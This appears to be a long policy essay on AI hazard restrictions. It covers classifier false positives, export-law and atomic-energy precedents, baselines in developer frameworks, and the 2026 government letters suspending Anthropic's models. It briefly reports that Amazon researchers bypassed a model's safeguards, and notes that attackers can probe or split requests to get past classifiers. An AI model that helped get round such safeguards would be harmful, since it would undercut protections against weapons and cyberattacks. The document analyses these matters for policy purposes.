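For half of all blocked requests to be dangerous, the classifier could wrongly block only about one harmless request in 100,000. So even when the classifier is good, a block is very weak evidence about the person who triggered it.

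The second row assumes that the developer can narrow the classifier without letting more dangerous requests through. Suppose instead that the share it catches falls from 99% to 95%. Four more dangerous requests then get through, and 85,000 more harmless ones get an answer, or roughly 21,000 for each dangerous one. Whether that is a good trade depends on how likely a dangerous answer is to lead to an attack, how bad the attack would be, and what the harmless requests were for. It also depends on how much a block hurts the user, which is less when a weaker model answers than when the user gets nothing. Anthropic justified its broad classifier in June by saying that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, which is a reason to accept many false positives but doesn't determine how many.

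## Whether information that is already public can be restricted

Some of the questions that Claude Fable 5 blocked came from undergraduate coursework, so the answers were in any university library. One objection is that it makes no sense to forbid what a library lends out. US law takes two opposite approaches to this problem. Export rules almost entirely exempt published information, while atomic energy law lets officials treat a fact as restricted even if a private citizen worked it out at home. AI developers mostly consider what a person could do without the model, which changes as other models improve.

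### Published information under export law

The export rules don't cover technology that has been made available to the public with no limit on passing it on. According to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, releasing it through a public library, an open conference, a subscription anyone can buy or an open website is enough. A researcher may also send a manuscript to a foreign journal's reviewers without a licence if the aim is to publish it.

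No export official has to approve the publication. Under guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the rules do not cover technology that becomes public through the very act in question. So an engineer who needs a licence to explain a process to one colleague in Malaysia could, under export law, post the same explanation online without one. That seems to defeat the aim of keeping dangerous knowledge from spreading. The exemption fits better with the aim of preserving an advantage over particular countries, because a licence can't preserve that advantage once everyone has the information. Other duties may still apply. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a scientist's Energy Department grant requires clearance before publication. Publishing without it would not break the export rules, but it could bring penalties under other laws.

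There are two exceptions. Some encryption software stays under export control after publication, and so do computer files for making certain firearms if they are ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer. A gunsmithing manual in a library is not controlled, though it is just as public as the files. The difference is probably how much skill the recipient still needs, because the files let a machine do the gunsmith's work.

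A separate exclusion covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied science whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely. It applies before publication, so a university laboratory can discuss ongoing work of this kind with foreign students. The exclusion stems from NSDD-189, a national security directive President Reagan issued in 1985, when officials feared that the Soviet Union was benefiting from American research. Under the directive, the government leaves fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and classifies it if national security requires control. The National Academies defended much the same policy for biology in 2004. Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information* lists only "qualifying" fundamental research. A researcher can lose the exclusion by letting a sponsor restrict publication.

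China's draft list of October 2026 also exempts technology that papers or open-source releases have made public.

### Restricted data and the hydrogen bomb article

Atomic energy law starts from the opposite assumption. Its category of Restricted Data, which Judge Warren (1979) quotes in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to generate energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. The Congressional Research Service's *Managing Secrecy* calls such information "born secret" because the restriction applies from the moment of creation. A history on the Federation of American Scientists website describes the 1946 Atomic Energy Act and its 1954 successor as the only US statutes that had, when the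 history was written, set up a programme to restrict the spread of information.

The best-known test of the law came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with a few college science courses and no security clearance, had spent about six months reading, visiting weapons plants and interviewing staff. He then wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, on how a hydrogen bomb works. The editors asked the Energy Department to check the article's accuracy. The department replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government went to court.

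The government argued that the article contained a core of information that nobody had published before. It also argued that even public information could be restricted if, when "drawn together, synthesized and collated", it threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. The magazine answered that anyone who searched diligently could find the data. A physicist at a government laboratory swore that a competent colleague could derive the data from an encyclopaedia article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors.

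Warren granted a preliminary injunction, mainly because he found concepts in the article that were vital to the bomb and that he could not find in public sources. He therefore didn't have to decide whether the government could restrict a compilation of purely public facts. He added that, even if some of the information was public, the court had to recognise Morland's skill in telling relevant facts from irrelevant ones. Warren conceded that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he thought the article could help a medium-sized country build one faster by offering "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He also reasoned that a later court could reverse a mistaken injunction, whereas mistakenly refusing one could lead to a nuclear war, which no court could undo.

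In June Warren refused to lift the injunction, although a researcher had found a detailed weapons report on the shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government said it had declassified the report by mistake, and Warren ruled that the mistake did not put it in the public domain. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter from Chuck Hansen, a programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby. It included a bomb design that Hansen had worked out from public sources without seeing Morland's. The government then gave up its case as moot, so no higher court ruled on its theory. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records only that the court dismissed the appeal on 1 October. *The Progressive* published the article in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*.

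Hansen's letter is good evidence for the magazine's claim that an amateur could get far with open sources, though his design was not as good as Morland's. The lawsuit had also made the right design easier to identify. Public sources had suggested several possible designs, and the government's filings tacitly confirmed that Morland's was broadly right. Scientists at Argonne, a government laboratory, complained that without those filings nobody could have deduced this from unclassified information. In December Morland published corrections to his article, based partly on what he had learned during the case.

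### The argument from availability

The magazine's defence is a version of a more general argument, which has three premises:

1. Anyone who wants the information can already get it from a public source.
2. People who can already get information gain no new ability to cause harm when somebody tells it to them again.
3. A restriction makes sense only if it reduces someone's ability to cause harm.

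If all three premises hold, restricting public information never makes sense. The third is mostly sound, though a company might reasonably refuse to help with a crime that it can't prevent. The first is weaker than it looks, because under export law a document counts as public if it is open to everyone, even if few people could find it and fewer could understand it. The second premise is the most doubtful.

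The government's phrase about collating is an early statement of the aggregation argument, which holds that harmless facts can become dangerous when someone assembles them. Suppose a project depends on ten public facts, each of which appears in print alongside plausible mistakes. A searcher who picks the right version 80% of the time has about an 11% chance of getting all ten right (0.8 to the tenth power). An expert who is right 95% of the time has about a 60% chance. A correct compilation gives both all ten facts without adding a new one, and it helps the less able searcher more. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and go unnoticed, so it exaggerates the benefit for anyone who can test each step.

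The aggregation argument has no obvious limit, because every textbook and review article is a compilation. Somebody would have to judge which compilations are dangerous, and the government's 1979 test offered little to go on except the expected harm. Chatbot users may also assemble the information themselves by asking harmless questions on different days.

Tacit skill, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down, makes published facts less dangerous because most readers lack the skill to use them. OpenAI reasons this way about nuclear weapons, since basic design information is public but isn't enough to build one. But a good tutor can help people learn the skill, which makes the tutor more dangerous than a library. OpenAI's biological and chemical category includes help with skill-building and laboratory work, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns a model that replaces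 scarce experts. Under either, a developer could find a model dangerous even if every fact it supplies is already published. How much manual skill people can learn from text probably varies a great deal from one technique to another.

The second premise fails most clearly when a model corrects a user's mistakes. Someone whose experiment has failed can describe what happened and ask what went wrong. A textbook may explain the general principle, but no published source diagnoses that particular error. Warren gave the example of French physicists who left an essential feature of the chain reaction out of an equation in the late 1930s. No nuclear physicist noticed for about a year, though the idea now seems elementary. A single sentence pointing out the omission could have saved them months. OpenAI's biological evaluations accordingly cover troubleshooting of laboratory processes as well as factual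 knowledge.

Human colleagues and online forums also correct mistakes, but a would-be attacker has good reason not to describe a suspicious project to a colleague.

The argument holds only for single facts. A model adds very little by repeating a sentence from a standard textbook to someone who could easily have looked it up. Blocking the sentence protects hardly anyone and annoys students.

### California's exclusion

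California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, comes close to this narrower claim. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. But according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the definition excludes risk from information in a model's answer if the public can already get it "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data).

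The exclusion depends on the form in which information is already public. It covers a paragraph that a model repeats from a textbook, but arguably not a working plan that the model pieces together from twenty scattered papers or a diagnosis of one user's failed experiment, because nobody has published either in a similar form. The statute's definitions don't specify how close a match "substantially similar" requires, so a developer has some room to argue that a plan is close enough to its sources. The exclusion affects only which risks count as catastrophic under the law, and doesn't oblige a developer to provide public information.

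Under the condition about foundation models, a developer can't argue that a dangerous answer is already public because a competitor's model gives it, even if that model is free. The condition is less clear if someone copies the model's answer onto a website, since the source is then arguably a web page. The distinction between web pages and model output will get harder to apply as more of the web comes from AI models.

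### Baseline years

OpenAI and Anthropic account for what is already available by comparing a new model with a baseline, the tools a person would have without it. OpenAI's baseline year for known biological and chemical threats is 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. For new weapons, Anthropic asks whether a team would "otherwise" need a world-leading specialist, and a footnote illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic gives no year for its lower threshold, which covers known kinds of weapon.

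The choice can decide the result. Suppose 25% of novices complete a dangerous task with a new model. This percentage and those below are invented, and neither company defines its threshold as a difference between two percentages.

| Tools available without the new model | Novices who succeed | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 2% | 23 percentage points |
| Best AI models of 2023 | 6% | 19 percentage points |
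| Today's open models | 24% | 1 percentage point |

The model and its answers are the same in each row. The model is a serious danger compared with what was available in 2021, but it adds almost nothing to what an open model that anyone can download today already provides.

One reason to move the baseline past 2021 is that attackers may now be able to use open models. If they can, blocking the same answer on a closed model hinders honest users and adds little safety. BioTIER's results suggest that this is a real possibility, since the most permissive model in that test is free to download. A fixed baseline also gets harder to test against, because volunteers who have never used a modern chatbot will become scarce and search engines now include AI answers. The short-lived export control on model weights is a precedent for a moving baseline, since the government meant to exempt models weaker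 than the best published ones.

The main argument for keeping the baseline year fixed is that small steps add up. Suppose each new model raises novices' success rate by 3 percentage points over the best free model before it, and a free model soon matches it. After ten rounds, the success rate has risen from 2% to 32%, though no single model added more than 3 points. With a moving baseline, every developer could truthfully report a small contribution to a large danger. Developers would also help raise the baseline against which they judge their own models. And a free model that looks equal on a test may be worse at the long, messy work of correcting a user's mistakes.

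The fixed baseline seems better for deciding whether a model is dangerous, and current alternatives are more relevant to deciding what a safeguard would achieve. Both companies' frameworks separate these questions to some extent. Anthropic says its Risk Reports will acknowledge significant absolute risk even where its own models add little to the risk others already pose. If it relies on that comparison to proceed when industry-wide risk is high, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic says it considers competitors because, if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

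OpenAI keeps 2021 as the baseline year in its threshold but may adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. It would do little to prevent one if the other developer released an open model with no safeguards, because even a very weak filter is more protective than none.

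## What makes each list binding

OpenAI can change the 2021 baseline in its threshold by amending its own framework, and its rules bind users because it owns the model they want to use. An engineer who thinks an entry on the Commerce Control List is out of date still has to get a licence, because Congress gave the Commerce Department power over exports. Life-science policy relies on scientists' need for federal money.

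### Statute, money and ownership

| Basis of authority | Whom it binds | What a breach can cost | Who is outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute (export control) | Anyone who exports a controlled item | Criminal prosecution | People who share the same information only with US persons at home |
| Public money (life-science policy) | Scientists and institutions that receive or seek federal funds | Current grants, and new ones for up to five years | Most privately funded laboratories |
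| Ownership and terms of service (AI developers' rules) | Users of that company's models | A refusal, a weaker model or a closed account | Users of other models |

Export rules apply to people who have never agreed to them. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal challenges that US AI rules might face, mentions an engineer charged with unlawfully exporting software that simulates nuclear reactions. The engineer argued that code is speech, but a federal court in Arizona upheld the indictment. But the Commerce Department may restrict only what Congress has authorized, so an exporter can object that an order goes beyond the statute.

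A grant condition is more like a contract. A biotechnology company that pays for its own experiments and never applies for federal money can do research that the 2026 policy would bar a university from doing with a grant, as long as no other law forbids it. A university that takes federal money has less freedom, because it must report dangerous gain-of-function work even when another funder pays for it. Scientists can turn the money down, but few university laboratories could manage without it, so the condition may change their behaviour almost as much as a ban would.

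An AI developer keeps its model's weights on computers it controls and sells access on its own terms. It can refuse a request or close an account without showing that the user has broken any law. It has much less control over an open model, since anyone who has downloaded the weights can run them without permission. A developer can also decide who gets a less restricted version. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, traces this practice back to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. RUSI sees reasonable arguments for tiered access but asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse there is for people who are denied access.

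A framework binds the company that wrote it less firmly than it binds users. OpenAI is supposed to halt development of a model rated Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards, but this commitment is self-imposed and OpenAI can amend it. However, some state laws now require large developers to publish their frameworks.

### Encryption code as speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech against the government, so it limits what officials can do under an export statute, even a very broad one. It doesn't bind Anthropic or OpenAI, so a user whose question triggers a classifier has no free-speech claim against the company.

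The main precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government controlled encryption software as if it were a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as an academic project. He argued that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech before it takes place, because it stopped him from teaching the program, presenting it at conferences or posting it in online discussions. US courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. A federal district court agreed with Bernstein in 1996, and so did a panel of the Ninth Circuit, an appeals court, in 1999.

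The panel's ruling in *Bernstein* covered source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, which computers run. The ruling is also not binding precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government loosened its encryption rules before the rehearing took place.

Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on a website, brought a similar case. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court also said judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. Under *Junger*, the government can therefore restrict a program that counts as speech if the program is dangerous enough.

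Mark and Scher apply this reasoning to AI. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, since engineers write, read and discuss them much as cryptographers discussed Snuffle. Weights are closer to object code because they instruct a machine and people don't discuss the trillions of numbers individually. A model's answers are probably protected as an amplified form of the user's speech. If this is right, the government would have the least trouble controlling weights and the most trouble controlling answers, even though hazard lists mainly cover answers.

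In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether model weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

### Licensing a model and classifying research

According to Mark and Scher, courts would probably treat a requirement to get approval before releasing a model as an administrative prior restraint, like a permit for a demonstration. Courts accept such schemes if they have four safeguards:

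- clear standards for granting or refusing permission
- prompt decisions
- access to judicial review
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

These safeguards are unnecessary if the rule regulates only the time, place or manner of speech, whatever its content. A requirement that every large model pass a security test might qualify. A rule that no model may explain how to make a certain weapon regulates content, so the government would have to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

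The government rarely meets this test, but Mark and Scher do not think it is impossible. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government bar a group from teaching designated terrorist organisations about law and conflict resolution, without requiring proof that those organisations were about to attack the United States. For AI, Mark and Scher suggest that regulators could show narrow tailoring by modelling their tests on Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, which they call "incomplete but ready templates". Other developers would then be subject to a rule based partly on thresholds that these companies wrote for their own products.

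Classifying AI research, the way atomic energy law restricts weapons data, would be much harder to defend. A classification label alone doesn't stop anyone from publishing, and if officials went to court to enforce it, they would be seeking a classic prior restraint. They would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The Supreme Court applied that standard in 1971, when the government failed to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified study of the Vietnam War.

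The government convinced one district judge that it had met the standard in the hydrogen bomb case of 1979, but everyone already knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that there had been no comparable demonstration for AI. Officials now have more evidence. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* mentions numerous incidents in which AI models hacked outside systems. These incidents still fall far short of the danger of a hydrogen bomb, and it would be hard to prove that one research paper would cause the next incident.

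### The letters of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a named activity, and has often sent them to chip companies about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes them as a familiar tool that often precedes a public rule, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

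The central sentence, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, required Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license" before exporting Fable 5 or its less restricted version, Mythos 5, "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". That included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply.

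Formally this was a licence requirement, not a ban. But Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, let alone apply for a licence for each of them, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Lutnick seems to have intended this. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a phone call that evening, "This means we can't have the model out," Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to people familiar with the call who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

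A second letter, on 26 June, let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" with the government, and he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

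The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic then began gradually restoring Fable 5 and said Mythos 5 was cleared for release to US organisations, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The models had been unavailable to the public for 18 days.

As far as is known, OpenAI received no such letter, but it had previewed GPT-5.6 to the government before launching it. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to "a small group of trusted partners". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as vetted by the federal government, but OpenAI said only that it had told the government of their participation. OpenAI also said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that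 the administration had approved a broad launch.

### Whether a model is technology

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence if an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users, or serving military-intelligence purposes, in countries such as China and Russia. Under either provision, the department still had to show that an AI model is something it can control and that letting a person use the model is an export.

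Early opinion was fairly favourable to the government. On 15 June the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. Bloomberg published the letter the next day. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written with the letter's text available, called the legal backing "novel and uncertain".

The statute defines technology by the item it is necessary for, and Mayer Brown objects that the letter named no such item for Fable or Mythos. The regulations do list "models" as an example of technology, but they have done so since at least 1996, so the word can't have referred to anything like Fable. Harvard Law Review adds that the department had no entry on its control list that it could rely on instead, because the Trump administration had abandoned the Biden-era rule on model weights.

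Rozenshtein thinks the answer depends on what the government was trying to control. Weights fit the definition best, since they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question, so controlling them would mainly have affected foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem. The government could also have been trying to control dangerous responses. Instructions for a cyberattack might be "information necessary" to use controlled hacking software, just as a chatbot's instructions for making a listed valve might be controlled technology.

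The theory about answers gives the government a more natural reading of the law, but it doesn't match Lutnick's letter, which named two models and no category of answer. Most of what Fable wrote for its users had nothing to do with any controlled item, and the department could hardly have known which future answers would involve one.

### Whether access is an export

If Fable was controlled technology, the government still had to explain how a foreign user received it. Receiving technology usually requires a release, in which someone reveals it to another person. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said in 2016 that neither "merely seeing an item briefly" nor having potential access to it is necessarily a release. A Fable user sees only its answers, not its weights or source code.

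Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* identifies the use of export controls on a continuous service as new. Lawyers had long accepted that the controls could cover software, but the rules assume that one party hands an identifiable item to another. Anthropic was offering a continuous service that customers could call from anywhere. In January, the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which was meant to close this gap.

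Harvard Law Review expects the government to base its argument on distillation, in which someone sends a model many questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese developers copied abilities from its models this way. The argument is that if enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, giving people access to it amounts to releasing it.

However, the regulations treat object code more leniently than source code. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet showing object code to a foreign person in the United States is not a deemed export. The case for restricting distillation may be stronger than this comparison suggests, because a well-funded laboratory can do it on a large scale. That would justify limits on bulk use or on particular laboratories, but it is a poor reason to cut off a Canadian accountant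 who asks ten questions a day.

Anthropic could also have argued that export rules don't cover software that is already widely available. Harvard Law Review calls this defence plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument about release. If using Fable reveals nothing about the underlying technology, four days of public use can't have published that technology. Anthropic would have had to argue that it had made the service public, not the model.

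### A military-intelligence rule applied worldwide

Even if both the model and access to it fell under export law, section 744.22 would be a strange basis for a worldwide order. The rule is about military intelligence in a short list of countries, which according to thezvi includes Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, along with countries in two of the most restricted export groups. The letter covered every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

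Mayer Brown accepts that reports of the models' offensive cyber abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the firm objects to extending that concern to everyone abroad, which it calls "without precedent".

The government might answer that intelligence officers can use an account in France or a company in Singapore, and that a developer that can't sort its users by nationality can't identify them either. This explains why a control limited to Chinese addresses would have let some of them through, but not why Anthropic's foreign researchers, whose identities the company knew, needed a licence for two weeks.

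Another statute would not have solved the problem. Treasury enforces sanctions under a law that covers a wider range of transactions, and its Russia sanctions already extend to some cloud services. But that law exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and Treasury has no equivalent of the is-informed letter. The Harvard Law Review concludes that no existing set of rules directly supported the order.

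### The order had no interagency review

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review of the June letter and that none was required. According to S&P Global (2026), an is-informed letter doesn't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. Kessler denied that the decision had rested on a phone call from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. "It was based on our evaluation of the risks", he said, adding that such assessments happen at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department.

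This answer is reasonable if the order depended on the military-intelligence rule alone. But Lutnick had also invoked the provision on emerging technologies, which has its own procedure. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, had asked in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817(b)(2)(B) before identifying the two models as emerging technology. Kessler's comparison of is-informed letters with licence applications doesn't settle whether the department may skip that process.

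The government's best reply is probably that the provision allows "interim" controls, which would be of little use if they had to wait for public comments. On that reading, the department could delay the process in an emergency, though it would presumably have to start it eventually. Lifting the order after 18 days made the question less pressing for Anthropic but did not resolve it for the next developer.

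The House members also asked whether the ability that worried the government was unique to Anthropic's models. A manufacturer can check a product against an ordinary entry on the control list, but the letter identified the hazard only by naming two products. A competitor's model with the same ability would have remained unrestricted, and its developer couldn't have learned from the letter which abilities to avoid.

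### Licensing without a licensing law

On 2 June, ten days before the first letter, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for developers to share advanced models with the government before release. The order stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licensing of AI models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government has built a licensing system anyway. Commerce officials stopped one company's release and decided when it could resume. Two weeks after the first letter, OpenAI limited its own release at the government's request and waited for approval to expand it. In the center's view, no single step amounts to licensing, but developers now know they need permission.

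Groups with very different politics have reached a similar conclusion. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes it as a licensing regime that is involuntary in practice. The post's main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get permission. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the same pattern as a "shadow AI policy" made through interventions in individual companies.

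*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and organisations could use the newest models. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had made that choice themselves, through their early-access programmes for cybersecurity partners. The White House rejects this description. According to the same article, an official told CNBC in July that the White House doesn't provide approvals for private companies' AI releases.

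"Licensing" is accurate for Anthropic between 12 and 30 June, when a letter legally required the company to have a licence to export its models. Whether the word fits OpenAI depends on why it agreed to a limited release, which we have to infer. It may have wanted good relations with the government, or shared some of the concern about its model. But Altman's reaction suggests that OpenAI would not have chosen the limited release, and it had just seen what happened to a competitor. Kessler later came close to stating the connection. When a House member asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied, according to S&P Global, that developers were now aware of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting models released outside the June framework.

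The government is better criticised for how it used the statute Lutnick cited than for acting without one. Congress wrote the export law to control what reaches foreigners, and officials used it to take a product away from Americans as well. Just Security had argued on 8 June that a permit system would need either existing statutory authority or a new law, and that courts would immediately block a system that had neither. Four days later the first letter took effect within hours, before any court could consider it, though a customer sued on 23 June. Mark and Scher had also concluded that Congress would need to pass a new law, because US courts expect clear authorisation before an agency decides a question of major economic and political importance.

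The alleged system would also do badly against the four safeguards for licensing speech, if a court applied them. The June letter contained no standard for granting a licence and ran "until further notice". It also put the burden on Anthropic to apply, whereas the safeguards would have put the burden on the government to justify a refusal. The framework under the June executive order might supply some standards, but the administration had not published it by October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

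RUSI contrasts this with the European Union, where the AI Office can demand information from developers and evaluate their models under published articles of the AI Act. In the United States each company has to negotiate separately, and RUSI warns that a company already in conflict with the government has little leverage to refuse. Anthropic was in that position because the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk in February. The Center for American Progress also worries that a president could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a model and deny it to the other's.

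### The case for acting fast

The case for the government begins with what it believed that Friday. Mythos-class models could find and exploit software flaws, and Fable's safeguards kept those abilities from the public. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, says that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown a way around the safeguards that could produce a working cyberweapon. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. On that account, the export order was a reluctant last resort.

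If that account is right, officials could not have waited for Congress or for public comments. An attacker might have needed only hours with the model, and nobody can take back an exploit once it has been used. The shutdown would also have done harm if it was a mistake, but the government could end it and did so within three weeks. Judge Warren had reasoned similarly about the hydrogen bomb article, when he preferred the error that a later court could correct.

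Officials also had few tools to choose from. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the United States lacks a trusted process for judging such risks and proportionate remedies for them, so the government falls back on emergency export controls and private pressure. Mayer Brown likewise says the department used the tools it had, and notes that more tailored controls could follow.

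Several critics accept much of this. thezvi, who thinks the June order was badly mistaken, says the White House "absolutely needs" the power to take a model like Fable offline for a good reason, and deserves some deference in an emergency. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate. Anthropic itself says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

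The order's weak point is whether there was an emergency. Anthropic says the demonstration it reviewed turned up a few minor flaws that were already known, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could find them without any bypass. The government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence of the bypass. Anthropic had an interest in minimising the problem, and a harmless demonstration can still expose a serious weakness in a safeguard. But if the ability was already available elsewhere, as Anthropic maintains, switching off Fable would have done little to keep it from attackers. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* leaves open whether the order reflected a legitimate security concern or a disproportionate response.

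Urgency can justify the first letter more easily than what followed. Officials who fear an imminent attack may have to act on incomplete evidence, but two weeks passed before the second letter. By then the department had evaluated the risks, and Lutnick had decided that the safeguards for Mythos 5 were adequate for the approved organisations. The department could have told other developers what "adequate" meant without revealing the bypass.

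Lawmakers have since proposed giving the government an explicit power to shut models down. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it dangerously unclear who would use this power, what they would shut down and when that would be justified. A statute would give the government a stronger legal basis than the June letters did, but only if Congress answered those questions instead of leaving them to the official who signs the order.

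## Which lists are secret and why

The public could read the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic only because Bloomberg printed it. The older hazard lists are mostly public, so anyone can look up the size of a controlled valve or the seven outcomes in the research policy. Several of the newer rules for AI are secret, usually on the grounds that publishing them would help the people they are meant to stop. That is a good reason for secrecy in only some cases.

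### What a secret list protects

Someone who wants to build a weapon may face dozens of plausible approaches, and a precise hazard list that marks three of them as dangerous helps them choose. The government's filings in the hydrogen bomb case accidentally gave this kind of help by confirming which of several possible designs was roughly right.

A precise list also shows exactly what is blocked and what is allowed. An attacker who knows what a classifier blocks can ask for something slightly different, or split a request into parts that are each allowed. A developer that knows the questions in a government test could train its model to fail them.

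The boundary is hard to hide, because anyone with an account can ask questions and see which ones the classifier blocks. Secrecy makes this slower, and the company may notice a user who keeps probing, but a patient attacker with several accounts can still learn a lot. Most honest users won't do this, so they may know less about the rule than the people it is aimed at.

One argument against secrecy is that people can't correct a rule they can't read, and can follow it only by staying well away from anything it might cover. The anonymous biologist who found that a question about a "human organ" was based on mouse genes could do so only because Anthropic had published that benchmark.

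The third objection is that people cannot consent to a rule without knowing roughly what it requires. It is weaker than the other two, since people can reasonably agree to a procedure whose details they will never see. For example, a citizen might accept that cleared officials keep a list of weapons secrets, provided the law specifies who keeps the list and what it is for.

How much weight these arguments deserve depends on what is hidden:

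| What may be hidden | Example | What an attacker would gain from publication |
|---|---|---|
| The category | Cyberattacks | Usually nothing |
| The criterion for deciding what falls into it | The level of hacking ability that triggers a review | A rough idea of the boundary, or an exact one if the criterion is very detailed |
| The evidence | Test questions, working exploits, weapons data | Often the hazardous knowledge itself |
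| The individual decision | A finding that one model needs review | Usually little, unless the decision points to a particular weakness |

There is a case for keeping most evidence secret, but very few categories. Criteria are harder to decide on, because people need them to comply. But a criterion can be useful without giving instructions for causing harm. OpenAI's published threshold for Critical cyber capability describes what a model must be able to do to hardened systems, and reading it doesn't help anyone do it. The thousands of labelled examples used to build a classifier would help an attacker much more.

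### The threshold for covered frontier models

*Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump issued on 2 June, told officials to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, decides whether a model has reached that threshold after consulting other officials. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so nobody has a right to see one.

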